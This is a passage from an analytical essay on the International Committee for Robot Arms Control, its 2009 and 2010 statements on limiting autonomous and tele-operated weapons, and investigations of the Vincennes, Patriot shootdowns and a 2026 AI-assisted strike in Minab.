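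Altmann thought the danger began with tele-operated weapons. He expected more trouble once the United States lost its near-monopoly on armed drones. Rivals would point such weapons at one another, terrorists might get them, and some governments would be more inclined to go to war if they could send fewer soldiers. He thought autonomous weapons would add many new ways to start a war by accident, possibly even a nuclear one.

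He did not explain how such an accident would happen, but Sparrow described a setting where it could. Major powers might keep heavily armed drones or unmanned submarines on permanent patrol just outside each other's airspace or waters. If the machines on both sides could return fire by themselves, a false radar reading might start an exchange of fire before any officer heard of it. Arms control specialists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side has a strong reason to shoot first. These patrols would weaken it by leaving each side less time to find out what was happening. Better software for recognising civilians would not reduce this danger. A human in the loop would help, since people might hesitate, but the drones would still be minutes from their targets.

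Altmann also feared that armed robots would weaken existing treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe covered categories such as tanks and combat aircraft, but a state could build armed ground robots that did not meet its definition of a tank or an armoured combat vehicle. States could also disagree about which drones were combat aircraft. New nuclear-armed drones would undermine the treaties that reduced nuclear weapons. These problems, too, would arise whether a person or a program fired the weapons.

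He wanted the law to explicitly require a human decision for each use of a weapon. He thought distinction and proportionality already ruled out autonomous attack for the next one or two decades, because machines would not reason as well as people, but he expected military and political pressure to lead to autonomous attack sooner. He conceded that if robots consistently outperformed humans, one could argue that the law and ethics of war would even demand replacing humans. He added that artificial intelligence at that level could endanger humanity and might itself have to be prohibited. Better machines could therefore undermine his legal argument, but not his argument about accidental war.

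The founders disagreed more about drones with a human in the loop. Altmann doubted that the remote strikes in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan complied with the laws of war. A drone can only shoot, he said, whereas soldiers on the spot can check people's identities, search them or detain them. Sparrow thought that using a tele-operated weapon would often be a moral duty if the alternative was to endanger a soldier. Sharkey had built much of his chapter around the objection that robots make killing easier by increasing the distance, but Sparrow considered this objection rather weak. Crossbows and cruise missiles also kill from a distance, he said, and drone operators at least see what they have done.

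### Two days in Sheffield

The four had read one another's papers before they met for two days in Sheffield in September 2009, with one of them taking part electronically. Sharkey later told Left Foot Forward (2010), a British political blog, that several of them had been dissatisfied with the lack of international discussion about robots in war. He said that he contributed technical knowledge and that Altmann had experience with the regulation of nuclear technology and nanotechnology.

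In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called on the international community to begin urgent discussions about arms control for military robots. They proposed that these should consider:

- the potential of such systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, with the principle that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people
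- limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons
- a prohibition on robot space weapons.

The first concern, about the threshold of conflict, applies to every armed robot. Sharkey argued in his chapter that dead soldiers coming home had been a major restraint on American military action since Vietnam, and that citizens would care much less about a war fought by machines. Keeping a human in the loop would not restore that restraint, because the operator is as safe as the programmer.

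The founders stated their principle about killing without qualification, but they proposed the prohibition only as a topic for discussion and did not claim that autonomous weapons were already illegal. The proposed ban also seems broader than the principle. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds is an armed autonomous system, so the ban would seem to cover it, but it does not decide to kill anyone. Canning could have accepted the principle and kept many of the machines he wanted. The committee had to deal with such cases when it drafted a longer text in Berlin a year later.

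The statement uses "man in the loop" only as a name for tele-operated weapons, and the founders did not treat the human's presence as a sufficient safeguard. They wanted to limit these weapons without banning them, a reasonable compromise between Altmann's distrust of drones and Sparrow's view that they were sometimes required. The limits also fit the fear of accidental war, since a short-range drone threatens a distant rival less. Sparrow had proposed similar limits in his own article, on range, munitions, time in the air and the capacity for autonomous action. He thought states should start with bilateral or regional agreements, because the United States and Israel were unlikely to accept restrictions until their competitors had comparable weapons.

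Of the five topics, only the prohibition on autonomous weapons would directly settle who decides to kill. The bans on nuclear arms and space weapons would apply even if a person controlled every shot. Read literally, the nuclear ban might also cover cruise missiles, which some states had already armed with nuclear warheads. The Berlin text narrowed that ban to new kinds of systems.

### "Man in the loop" in the news

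The press made the loop more prominent than the founders had. *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots* (Fleming, 2009) reported the founding in New Scientist on 30 September. It mentioned the proposed bans on nuclear weapons and space weapons, but not the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Fleming wrote that ICRAC feared the principle of keeping a "man in the loop" would be eroded. The founders had used that phrase for a class of weapons they wanted to restrict, but Fleming used it for the principle they were defending. The word "eroded" is also closer to Singer's gradual drift than to the staged plan that Sharkey described.

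This version spread to other sites. Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009) repeated the sentence about erosion the next day. TMCnet's *New Group Aims to Curb Military Use of Robots* (2009), a trade site's summary of the New Scientist report, began with space and nuclear weapons, then said the committee was concerned about the loss of direct human oversight.

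Fleming also asked for a response from Michael Codner, director of military sciences at RUSI, who thought it made perfect sense to use robots to clear mines. Codner conceded that if robots became unpredictable because they made their own decisions, it would be difficult to hold the user responsible, which is close to Sparrow's argument. But he thought this was some way off and that there was time for ethics and law to deal with it. Altmann would have seen that as a reason to begin preventive arms control at once, since it works best before armed forces have bought the weapons.

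After the committee's Berlin workshop, The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010) mocked the founders' credentials and Sharkey's example of the little girl with the ice cream. It also objected that without drones, states would go back to bloodier attacks by manned bombers, and cited Dresden and the Tokyo fire raids as examples of what happens when humans make the decisions. This is a fair warning against assuming that human control means restraint, and it raises a real question about the limits on tele-operated weapons, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's worry about responsibility or Altmann's about accidental war.

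Governments responded more slowly than journalists. Altmann said in his interview that not many had reacted so far, although armed forces were inviting committee members to speak at their conferences. In May 2014 several members attended a first multilateral meeting in Geneva, and Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had fulfilled the first part of its mission. States had not yet agreed to prohibit anything.

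## The Berlin Statement of 2010: its text, votes and disagreements

In 2009 the founders of ICRAC only listed topics for governments to discuss. Altmann told the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that the committee wanted to work out concrete limits and hoped some states would then take the initiative. ICRAC invited experts to a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. The German Foundation for Peace Research and the British Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust supported the meeting.

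### Who came and who signed

According to *Arms Control for Robots*, a project page by the German foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, the organisers meant to invite most of the scholars who had written about the ethics, law or security of unmanned vehicles. They also wanted some military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, politicians or their staff, and a few non-governmental organisations. Three days before the workshop, Wallach and Allen (2010) named 18 expected participants on their blog. The list included Arkin but not Singer, and Wallach later mentioned having been in Berlin with Arkin.

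A majority of the participants voted for the Berlin Statement, and 21 people signed it. They included Krishnan, Wallach, Allen and the four founders, but not Arkin. Most of the signatories were academics, and ten worked in Germany. None listed a government department as an employer, although Frank Sauer worked at the German armed forces' university in Munich.

Only eight of the 18 people on Wallach and Allen's list signed the statement. The other ten did not necessarily oppose it, since some may not have attended, and ICRAC notes that some participants could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. But ICRAC also recorded disagreement among participants about the details of the text and about "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy". The published statement has no voting figures and no account of who objected to what.

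In a comment quoted by The Register, Sharkey said everyone at the meeting acknowledged that armed robots raised ethical and strategic problems, especially through civilian casualties and rapid proliferation. He said they also agreed that states should act to prevent the indiscriminate use of these weapons. Arkin could accept all of that and keep building his ethical governor. The signed text is therefore good evidence of what the founders and their allies wanted, but not of a consensus among experts.

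ICRAC's website dates the vote to October 2010, which is probably a mistake. Wallach and Allen posted an excerpt of the statement, with a link to the full text, on 25 September in *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010). Marchant and colleagues cite a version dated 22 September, the last day of the workshop.

### "Control, determine, or decide"

Participants at the workshop discussed what it means for a machine to "decide" to kill someone, according to the lawyer Joanne Mariner, who briefed them on international law and wrote from the workshop for FindLaw. The signatories declared it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in conflict or war, but they did not define "decide" and left definitions to whoever negotiated a treaty.

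The word "loop" does not appear in the statement. In 2009 the founders had written of "man in the loop" systems, which the Berlin text calls "tele-operated". The drafters did not explain the change, but it meant that a government could not satisfy their principle merely by pointing out that a human was in the loop.

The verb "determine" covers more than "decide". Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who presented the first version of the statement, later said that a machine might determine the use of force by, for example, narrowing the options. Suppose the software on a perimeter gun marks one figure as hostile and offers a soldier a choice between firing now and losing the target. The gun waits for the soldier's command, so a human is in the loop, but on Gubrud's reading the machine may still have determined the result.

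The signatories also required that at least one person be personally responsible and legally accountable for each decision and its foreseeable consequences. This requirement alone would let an army send out an autonomous robot and name a commander to take the blame, which Sparrow had thought unfair, but the ban on machine decisions prevents that. Gubrud later wrote that a commander cannot accept responsibility in advance for a robot's individual attacks in circumstances nobody can fully anticipate, and that claiming to do so would be "a mere pretense of responsibility".

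A footnote lists four kinds of decision to which the principle should apply:

- killing a person or using lethal force against one
- using force that injures or incapacitates a person
- starting combat or a violent engagement between military units
- starting a war, whether between states or against non-state actors.

The mention of incapacitating force rules out Singer's suggestion that robots might use non-lethal weapons without human approval. The mention of military units addresses Altmann's fear of accidental war, because the statement would apply to two groups of patrolling drones with nobody aboard. It is less clear whether a machine could destroy an empty lorry, as Canning might have wanted. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include the general ban on attacking property that Gubrud later wanted.

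### From "should consider" to "we believe"

The founders' Mission Statement had proposed that a discussion "should consider" prohibiting autonomous weapons. The Berlin signatories wrote that they believed an arms control regime was urgently needed to prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots, along with robotic space weapons and new kinds of nuclear-armed robots. The word "further" is ambiguous, because a state could argue that it exempts autonomous weapons already in service.

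The limits on tele-operated weapons were also more detailed than in 2009. The signatories wanted to restrict:

- the range and payload of these vehicles
- their endurance, meaning how long they can stay in action
- the number that each state could field, by class and capability
- armed vehicles below a minimum size.

Altmann favoured numerical caps and had long recommended limits on very small robots, but he saw the whole list as a compromise. In their editorial, Altmann and colleagues report his argument that a complete ban on new uncrewed armed vehicles might be in the long-term interest of even the leading military powers, though he conceded that they were unlikely to agree to one soon.

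These limits would support the ban on autonomous weapons, though they would not keep a person in charge of each shot. A state that secretly switched its drones to autonomous attack would at least have fewer of them, with shorter ranges and smaller weapons.

The signatories also wrote that a vehicle had no right to violate a state's sovereignty just because nobody was aboard. This objection applied even to drones that people controlled, including those used in American strikes in countries such as Pakistan. They also thought that armed robots were speeding up warfare, which made it harder for people to make responsible decisions.

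### Why Gubrud wanted a new principle

Gubrud explained his thinking about two years later in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that ICRAC published but did not endorse. He had told the workshop that the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" could become the core of a convention. He thought that almost everyone who considered such machines found them abhorrent, and that this revulsion could drive a worldwide movement against them.

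He called the rule the Principle of Human Control and wanted the participants to declare it as a new principle. It was consistent with the laws of war, but he did not think it necessarily followed from them. Existing law contained no such principle because the threat was new. Machines were only then approaching the point where people might trust them with lethal decisions.

Most critics of autonomous weapons argued from the existing rules, and Gubrud thought their case was vulnerable. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times. Critics inferred that an autonomous weapon must be able to make this distinction itself. But the "parties" are normally states, and a state or a commander might meet the obligation by choosing carefully where to send the weapon and accepting some risk of error. People also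 make errors when they see a figure through smoke or come under fire, and the law does not require them to be perfect.

Gubrud questioned whether proportionality is harder for a machine to judge. Human commanders, Gubrud argued, have little objective basis for deciding what is excessive, apart from examples and precedents, which a programmer could put in a database. Commanders also know that someone may review their decisions afterwards, and people could review a machine's decisions in the same way.

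He compared an autonomous robot with the weapon it might replace. If an army would otherwise drop a 500-pound bomb on a house, a robot that goes in and shoots only people carrying weapons would probably kill fewer civilians. A tele-operated robot might do even better, but its radio link could fail, or the robot might be too small to send back good video.

His most awkward case is a homing missile that can call off its own attack. If it detected people near the target in the last fraction of a second, too late for a human to intervene, it could disarm itself and fly on to an open area. A lawyer concerned about civilians should welcome the missile because it would save lives, but the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill.

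Gubrud concluded that concern for civilians justified regulating autonomous weapons and introducing them slowly until they worked well enough, but not banning them permanently. He wanted a ban because he feared that people would lose control of conflict itself. In a war between people, someone can eventually decide that enough blood has been spilled. He doubted that anyone would program a military machine to consider that it might be in the wrong, or even knew how to tell it when to give up.

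This argument would still hold if software improved, whereas Sharkey's objection about recognising civilians might not. But a government can simply disagree with it. A lawyer who shows that a weapon violates the Geneva Conventions can tell a state that it is already bound by them, while Gubrud had to persuade the state to accept a new obligation. His case therefore relied heavily on the supposed revulsion, for which he offered no figures. Some support came from an unlikely group, people at a conference on unmanned systems in Denver, whom Dabringer surveyed in August 2010. By Wallach and Allen's summary, they generally disapproved of robots using weapons autonomously. A majority also saw a need for new international legislation. However, people who disapprove of a weapon in a survey may still want it once a rival has it.

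### Phalanx guns, mines and sentries

The signatories accepted that a treaty might make exceptions to their principle for kinds of automation long customary in weapons and security systems, and for cases where there was a compelling argument that automation was necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat.

Gubrud thought any credible treaty would need an exception for guns such as the Phalanx, which shoot down missiles about to hit a ship. The crew may die before anyone can identify the missile and approve the shot. In the ICRAC essay he argued that these guns should stay switched off until there is warning of an attack, and fire only at weapons heading for a place or vehicle with people in it. He also wanted someone to supervise them continuously and be held accountable for failing to intervene when the available information shows an error.

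None of these conditions is in the Berlin Statement, and without them the exceptions could allow much of what the rule prohibits. Mines have been customary for well over a century, and both Krishnan and Canning had cited them as a precedent for autonomous weapons. A government could present almost any new robot as a more advanced mine or a slower homing missile. Read literally, the exception for custom would even cover anti-personnel mines, which most states had already banned.

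The exception for immediate threats has a similar problem. It plainly covers C-RAM, the gun that shot down mortar rounds over American bases. But an army could also invoke it for machines that would decide to kill a person, such as a sentry gun that protects a barracks from infiltrators or a robot that shoots back at a sniper firing on the soldiers beside it.

The signatories rejected any claim that military necessity required robots to decide on violent force to defend themselves or defeat their opponents. According to Singer, Pentagon lawyers thought a drone could fire first at a radar that had illuminated it. Under the Berlin principle, the drone could not do this by itself, because no human life was in danger. The signatories recognised that this rule might make armed robots less effective, particularly against one another, and said they would welcome that.

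A treaty could set a clearer limit by allowing automatic fire at a mortar round and forbidding it at a person. Two of the signatories, Gubrud and Altmann, proposed this three years later in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They would exempt only strictly defensive systems under human supervision, where lives are at stake and people are too slow to respond. The system would have to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed, and it could never engage human targets by itself. The exemption would cover the Phalanx and C-RAM, but not the sentry gun or the robot that shoots at snipers.

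Mines remained a difficulty. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could treat very simple devices, including mines and heat-seeking missiles, as merely "automatic" and exclude them. The treaty might then cover a mine that tried to tell soldiers from children but not one that kills whoever steps on it. This is defensible because another treaty deals with anti-personnel mines, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that a human must decide.

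Exceptions can also grow, as Singer had observed inside the Pentagon. Gubrud pointed to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. States accepted these weapons because they were less likely to harm civilians than ordinary cluster bombs. Gubrud wrote that the same reasoning would make it hard to object to a version with even better software for choosing whether to fire, though such a weapon could reasonably count as autonomous.

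### Checking who gave the order

The signatories described their principle as "verifiable and enforceable". This was optimistic, and several of them knew the difficulties. Krishnan had argued the year before that inspectors could not detect a change of software. Wallach and Allen set out their doubts in *Framing Robot Arms Control*, in the 2013 special issue that the founders edited. They still thought that machines should never decide to start using lethal force, but they expected negotiators to struggle to define autonomy and inspectors to struggle to establish what a given robot could do.

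Wallach later developed the point about definitions in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where he described lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to most weapons. He imagined a walking robot that carries explosives to the coordinates of a military outpost and blows itself up. While it is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot has almost no intelligence, so a treaty that applied only to intelligent machines would not cover it. A treaty that required a person to inspect the site just before the explosion would, but it might also cover cruise missiles, which states would want to keep.

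Wallach and Allen proposed that the American president issue an executive order limiting the use of lethal force by the country's autonomous weapons. Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014) recounts that Wallach had the idea at an airport in Washington and that his proposal began circulating in February 2012. If other countries followed, the principle might become part of international law without a long treaty negotiation. In *Terminating the Terminator*, Wallach (2013) called for an international principle that machines should not make decisions harmful to humans, with the hard cases to be settled afterwards. He presented this as less than an absolute ban. It resembles the statement he had signed in Berlin, which also began with a principle and left the definitions until later. An executive order would be quicker than a treaty, but it would bind only one country, and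 a later president could revoke it.

Gubrud and Altmann agreed that nobody could verify that a weapon had no autonomous mode hidden in its software. They proposed to check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack, an approach that Asaro had already presented in Berlin. Their version would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
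2. When the operator gives the order to fire, a sealed device computes a "hash" of this record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. It stores the hash with the time. The authors call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time. The state keeps the records themselves, so the inspectors learn no military secrets.
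5. If there is evidence that a weapon attacked autonomously, the organisation asks for the record, checks it against the hash, and confirms that the order came before the shot.

The scheme could show, without inspection of source code, that someone had tampered with a record or that a registered weapon had fired without an order. But it would not detect an unregistered drone, and Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. They relied partly on detecting weapons before deployment, since armed forces would have to test autonomous weapons extensively before relying on them, and large test programmes are hard to hide.

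A matching hash would show that an operator had given the order, but not that he had thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted a separate rule requiring the commander to hold fire unless he had enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

### From the Guardian to The Register

The Guardian published *Robot warfare* (Bowcott, 2010) four days before the workshop began. Bowcott wrote that manufacturers insisted there was always a man in the loop to authorise operations. Sharkey told him that they were increasingly talking about a man "on the loop", with one person controlling a swarm. Much of the article was about drones with human operators, including civilian deaths and the risk that terrorists would obtain the aircraft. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, who later signed the statement, said all the arms fairs were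 now selling drones.

During the workshop, Sharkey gave another reason to distrust governments' promises to keep a human in the loop. He told Gibson (*Humans versus robots*, 2010) that nobody would make clear whether a person was piloting an armed robot, only working its weapons, or doing neither. He cited the Crusher, the South Korean sentry robot and Taranis, a British prototype aircraft. If he was right, voters could not tell whether their government had kept that promise.

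The *New York Times* (2010) mentioned the meeting on 27 November. In ICRAC's excerpt, the newspaper reported that an international group including human rights advocates and government officials had called for agreements to limit tele-operated and autonomous weapons. The excerpt makes the support look broader than it was, because it leaves out the dissent and no signatory listed a government post. The newspaper also raised the signatories' concern about speed, giving the example of an automatic gun that could shoot an attacker faster than a soldier could, but without a soldier's attention to the subtler facts of the situation.

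The Register mocked Sharkey's claim about what "everyone" had acknowledged. It suggested that he was using the word in "a rather exclusive sense" to mean the four founders and like-minded guests such as Wright. That was unfair to the workshop, since Arkin had attended, but it reasonably described the people who signed.

Scholars who did not share the statement's main demand also used it. Marchant, Arkin and their colleagues quoted only its call for a discussion of the dangers and noted that not all the participants had supported it. They wrote that there was much room for debate about which restrictions should apply, if any. Like the founders in 2009, they proposed a discussion without deciding how it should end.

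### Human Rights Watch joins the campaign

The founders had hoped that a state would take up their cause, but campaigning groups did so instead. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions and later helped run the British group Article 36, approached ICRAC early on and discussed its concerns with other organisations. In February 2012, according to Altmann and colleagues, Human Rights Watch contacted the committee to ask how autonomous weapons related to the laws of war. In October the two organisations met in New York with Article 36, Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, and agreed to form a coalition to campaign for a treaty.

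Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, followed in November. It kept ICRAC's demand for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and its concern that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such weapons did. But it left out the limits on tele-operated weapons, argued mainly from existing laws of war, which Gubrud had thought insufficient, and brought back the loop as a way of classifying robotic weapons.

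## Did a person in the loop still decide?

Altmann wanted the law to require a human decision for each use of a weapon. Such a rule protects people only if the human's approval can change what happens, and Singer doubted that it often did. Official investigations of his two main examples support his doubt much more strongly for the Patriot missile batteries in 2003 than for the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.

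### Four settings on a warship

Aegis links a ship's radar to its missiles and guns through a computer called Command and Decision. By the 2010s, Navy officers described its settings for firing somewhat differently from the four modes that Singer lists:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Carries out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit it | Decides whether to fire |
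| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Must still act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Can stop it |

Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, while the other three keep a human in it. A crew can combine them, for instance by using Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give little warning, and Auto SM against aircraft. The ship then has a human on the loop for missiles and in the loop for aircraft at the same time. The captain decides which of these rules to activate.

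Singer writes that the *Vincennes* was in Semi-Automatic mode, the least autonomous of the four he describes. If he is right, the case is a good test of whether human approval protects anyone.

### What the crew of the *Vincennes* believed

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. Singer writes that the computer's icon for the plane made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter, and that the crew trusted the icon over the data because none of them would challenge the computer.

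The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives nearly the opposite account. Fogarty's team could use the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight and many of the crew's button presses second by second. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily and transmitted only a civilian identification code. Aegis had the right information available on the crew's consoles.

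The F-14 identification came from a sailor who used a separate instrument to read the plane's identification code. He kept the plane selected for almost 90 seconds after take-off, but the instrument's range setting did not follow a moving aircraft, so it was still receiving signals from the area around the airport. Fogarty thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the plane on the large screen. An operator had already classed the plane as "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming out of Iran.

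The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might. It was above 12,000 feet, and his own console would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to see what one expects, as an explanation. Arkin hoped robots would not share this tendency. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

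In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, gives a third explanation, which puts more of the blame on the system. He writes that the captain asked about the plane by its first track number, 4474. By then the computer had switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship had given it, and 4474 belonged to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The answer "descending" therefore described the jet, not the airliner.

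Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number. His timeline gives Cox some support. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but two crew members remembered the target's speed as 445 and 450 knots, close to the 448 knots of the aircraft that then held number 4474. This doesn't prove that Cox is right, since the crew's memories were unreliable in other ways. Several remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, when it was at almost 13,000. It fell back to 7,800 only after the missiles had hit it.

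Singer is also wrong that nobody objected. One officer saw the plane climbing, jumped up and told the captain it was possibly a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. He had already said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the plane was about half that distance away and then turned the firing key himself. An officer also had to complete the authorisation, and he repeatedly pressed the wrong button. Each time, the system prompted him to select a weapon, and it did not launch until he did.

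In this case, people plainly made the decision. The officer who advised the captain on air threats later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. One of the computer's rules for labelling aircraft as enemies applied only at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed.

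### Where trust in Aegis did matter

Singer's suspicion fits two officers outside the ship better than it fits the crew. He writes that the captain could fire without asking a superior because the Navy trusted Aegis so much. In fact, the *Vincennes* asked the commander of the American task force, who agreed but ordered the ship to warn the plane first. According to the US Department of Defense inquiry, he agreed partly because he trusted Aegis, and he could not check the identification in the time available. His approval therefore put a second person in the loop without adding information from another source.

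The other officer commanded the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate with a less capable radar. He correctly judged that the plane was no threat. But he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information, Cox writes, and did not pass on his assessment. He had no way of knowing that the data from the *Vincennes*'s own system supported his judgment. This is close to what Singer meant, since a man with the right answer deferred to a machine he believed to be superior.

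The Navy had an interest in clearing Aegis, an expensive system, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior officers had feared for weeks that it would suffer from the disaster too. But the crew of the *Sides* also saw the plane climb and read its civilian code, so the Navy's tapes are not the only evidence against the operators.

The investigators also did not see the operators as the only problem. Altitude did not appear on the large screens the captain used, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended work on the displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Nobody faced discipline, and the US Department of Defense told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure that it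 had reported.

Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the plane would still have been an unidentified, presumably hostile aircraft heading for the ship, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, the order to presume aircraft from Iran hostile had largely determined the captain's decision before the airliner took off, and he had only a few minutes to find a reason to overrule it.

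### One minute at a Patriot battery

Fifteen years later, shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them.

Singer writes that Patriot crews had only a few seconds to decide. The crew in this case had about a minute, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane when its flight path changed. But the army trains Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

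The soldiers also had few ways to check the classification. The programmers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

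UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There is much less public evidence on this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns, but only a summary of its report is public. One aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The board called Patriot's operating protocol largely automatic and noted, like the British investigators, that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

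The board thought this arrangement suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who approved every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The actual proportion was lower but still high. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

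Singer's reading fits the Tornado case, at least. The crew had the authority and time to hold fire, but their training and equipment gave them little reason to. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Gubrud and Altmann later proposed that a commander hold fire unless he can identify the target without relying on the machine's assessment. That rule would have saved the Tornado, but it would also have left the battery exposed if the missile had been real, which explains why supporters of a ban were willing to make exceptions for defence against incoming weapons.

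### Automation bias in experiments

An inquiry cannot establish whether the Patriot crew would have done better without the computer's advice, but experimenters can give an automated aid to some people and not others, then compare how well they do.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task for *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). The students watched gauges and responded to events. Half had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

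This shows that an aid can make people worse at noticing what they would otherwise have seen, but not that they do worse overall, which also depends on how often the aid is wrong and how many human errors it prevents. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and trained operators may behave differently. The Patriot crew's training, though, had taught them to trust the system.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to the military one in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser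 as highly competent. Automation bias therefore varies with the person and the circumstances, and it does not make human approval worthless everywhere. An army can make the bias worse by telling operators that the system is excellent, or perhaps reduce it by teaching them how the system fails.

Neither experiment describes the *Vincennes* well. The students followed a computer's advice and ignored gauges. The ship's officers believed their colleagues instead of the computer's data, which they ignored, so a rule against over-reliance on machines would not have saved the airliner.

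### The school in Minab

The Aegis and Patriot crews were defending themselves and had minutes at most. There is usually more time to choose a building to bomb, so human approval ought to mean more. A strike in 2026 casts doubt on that, although the most important facts are still secret.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026).

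Much of the public information about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan, they named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI. Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon blamed AI, though AI was only one of the four causes the officials named. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

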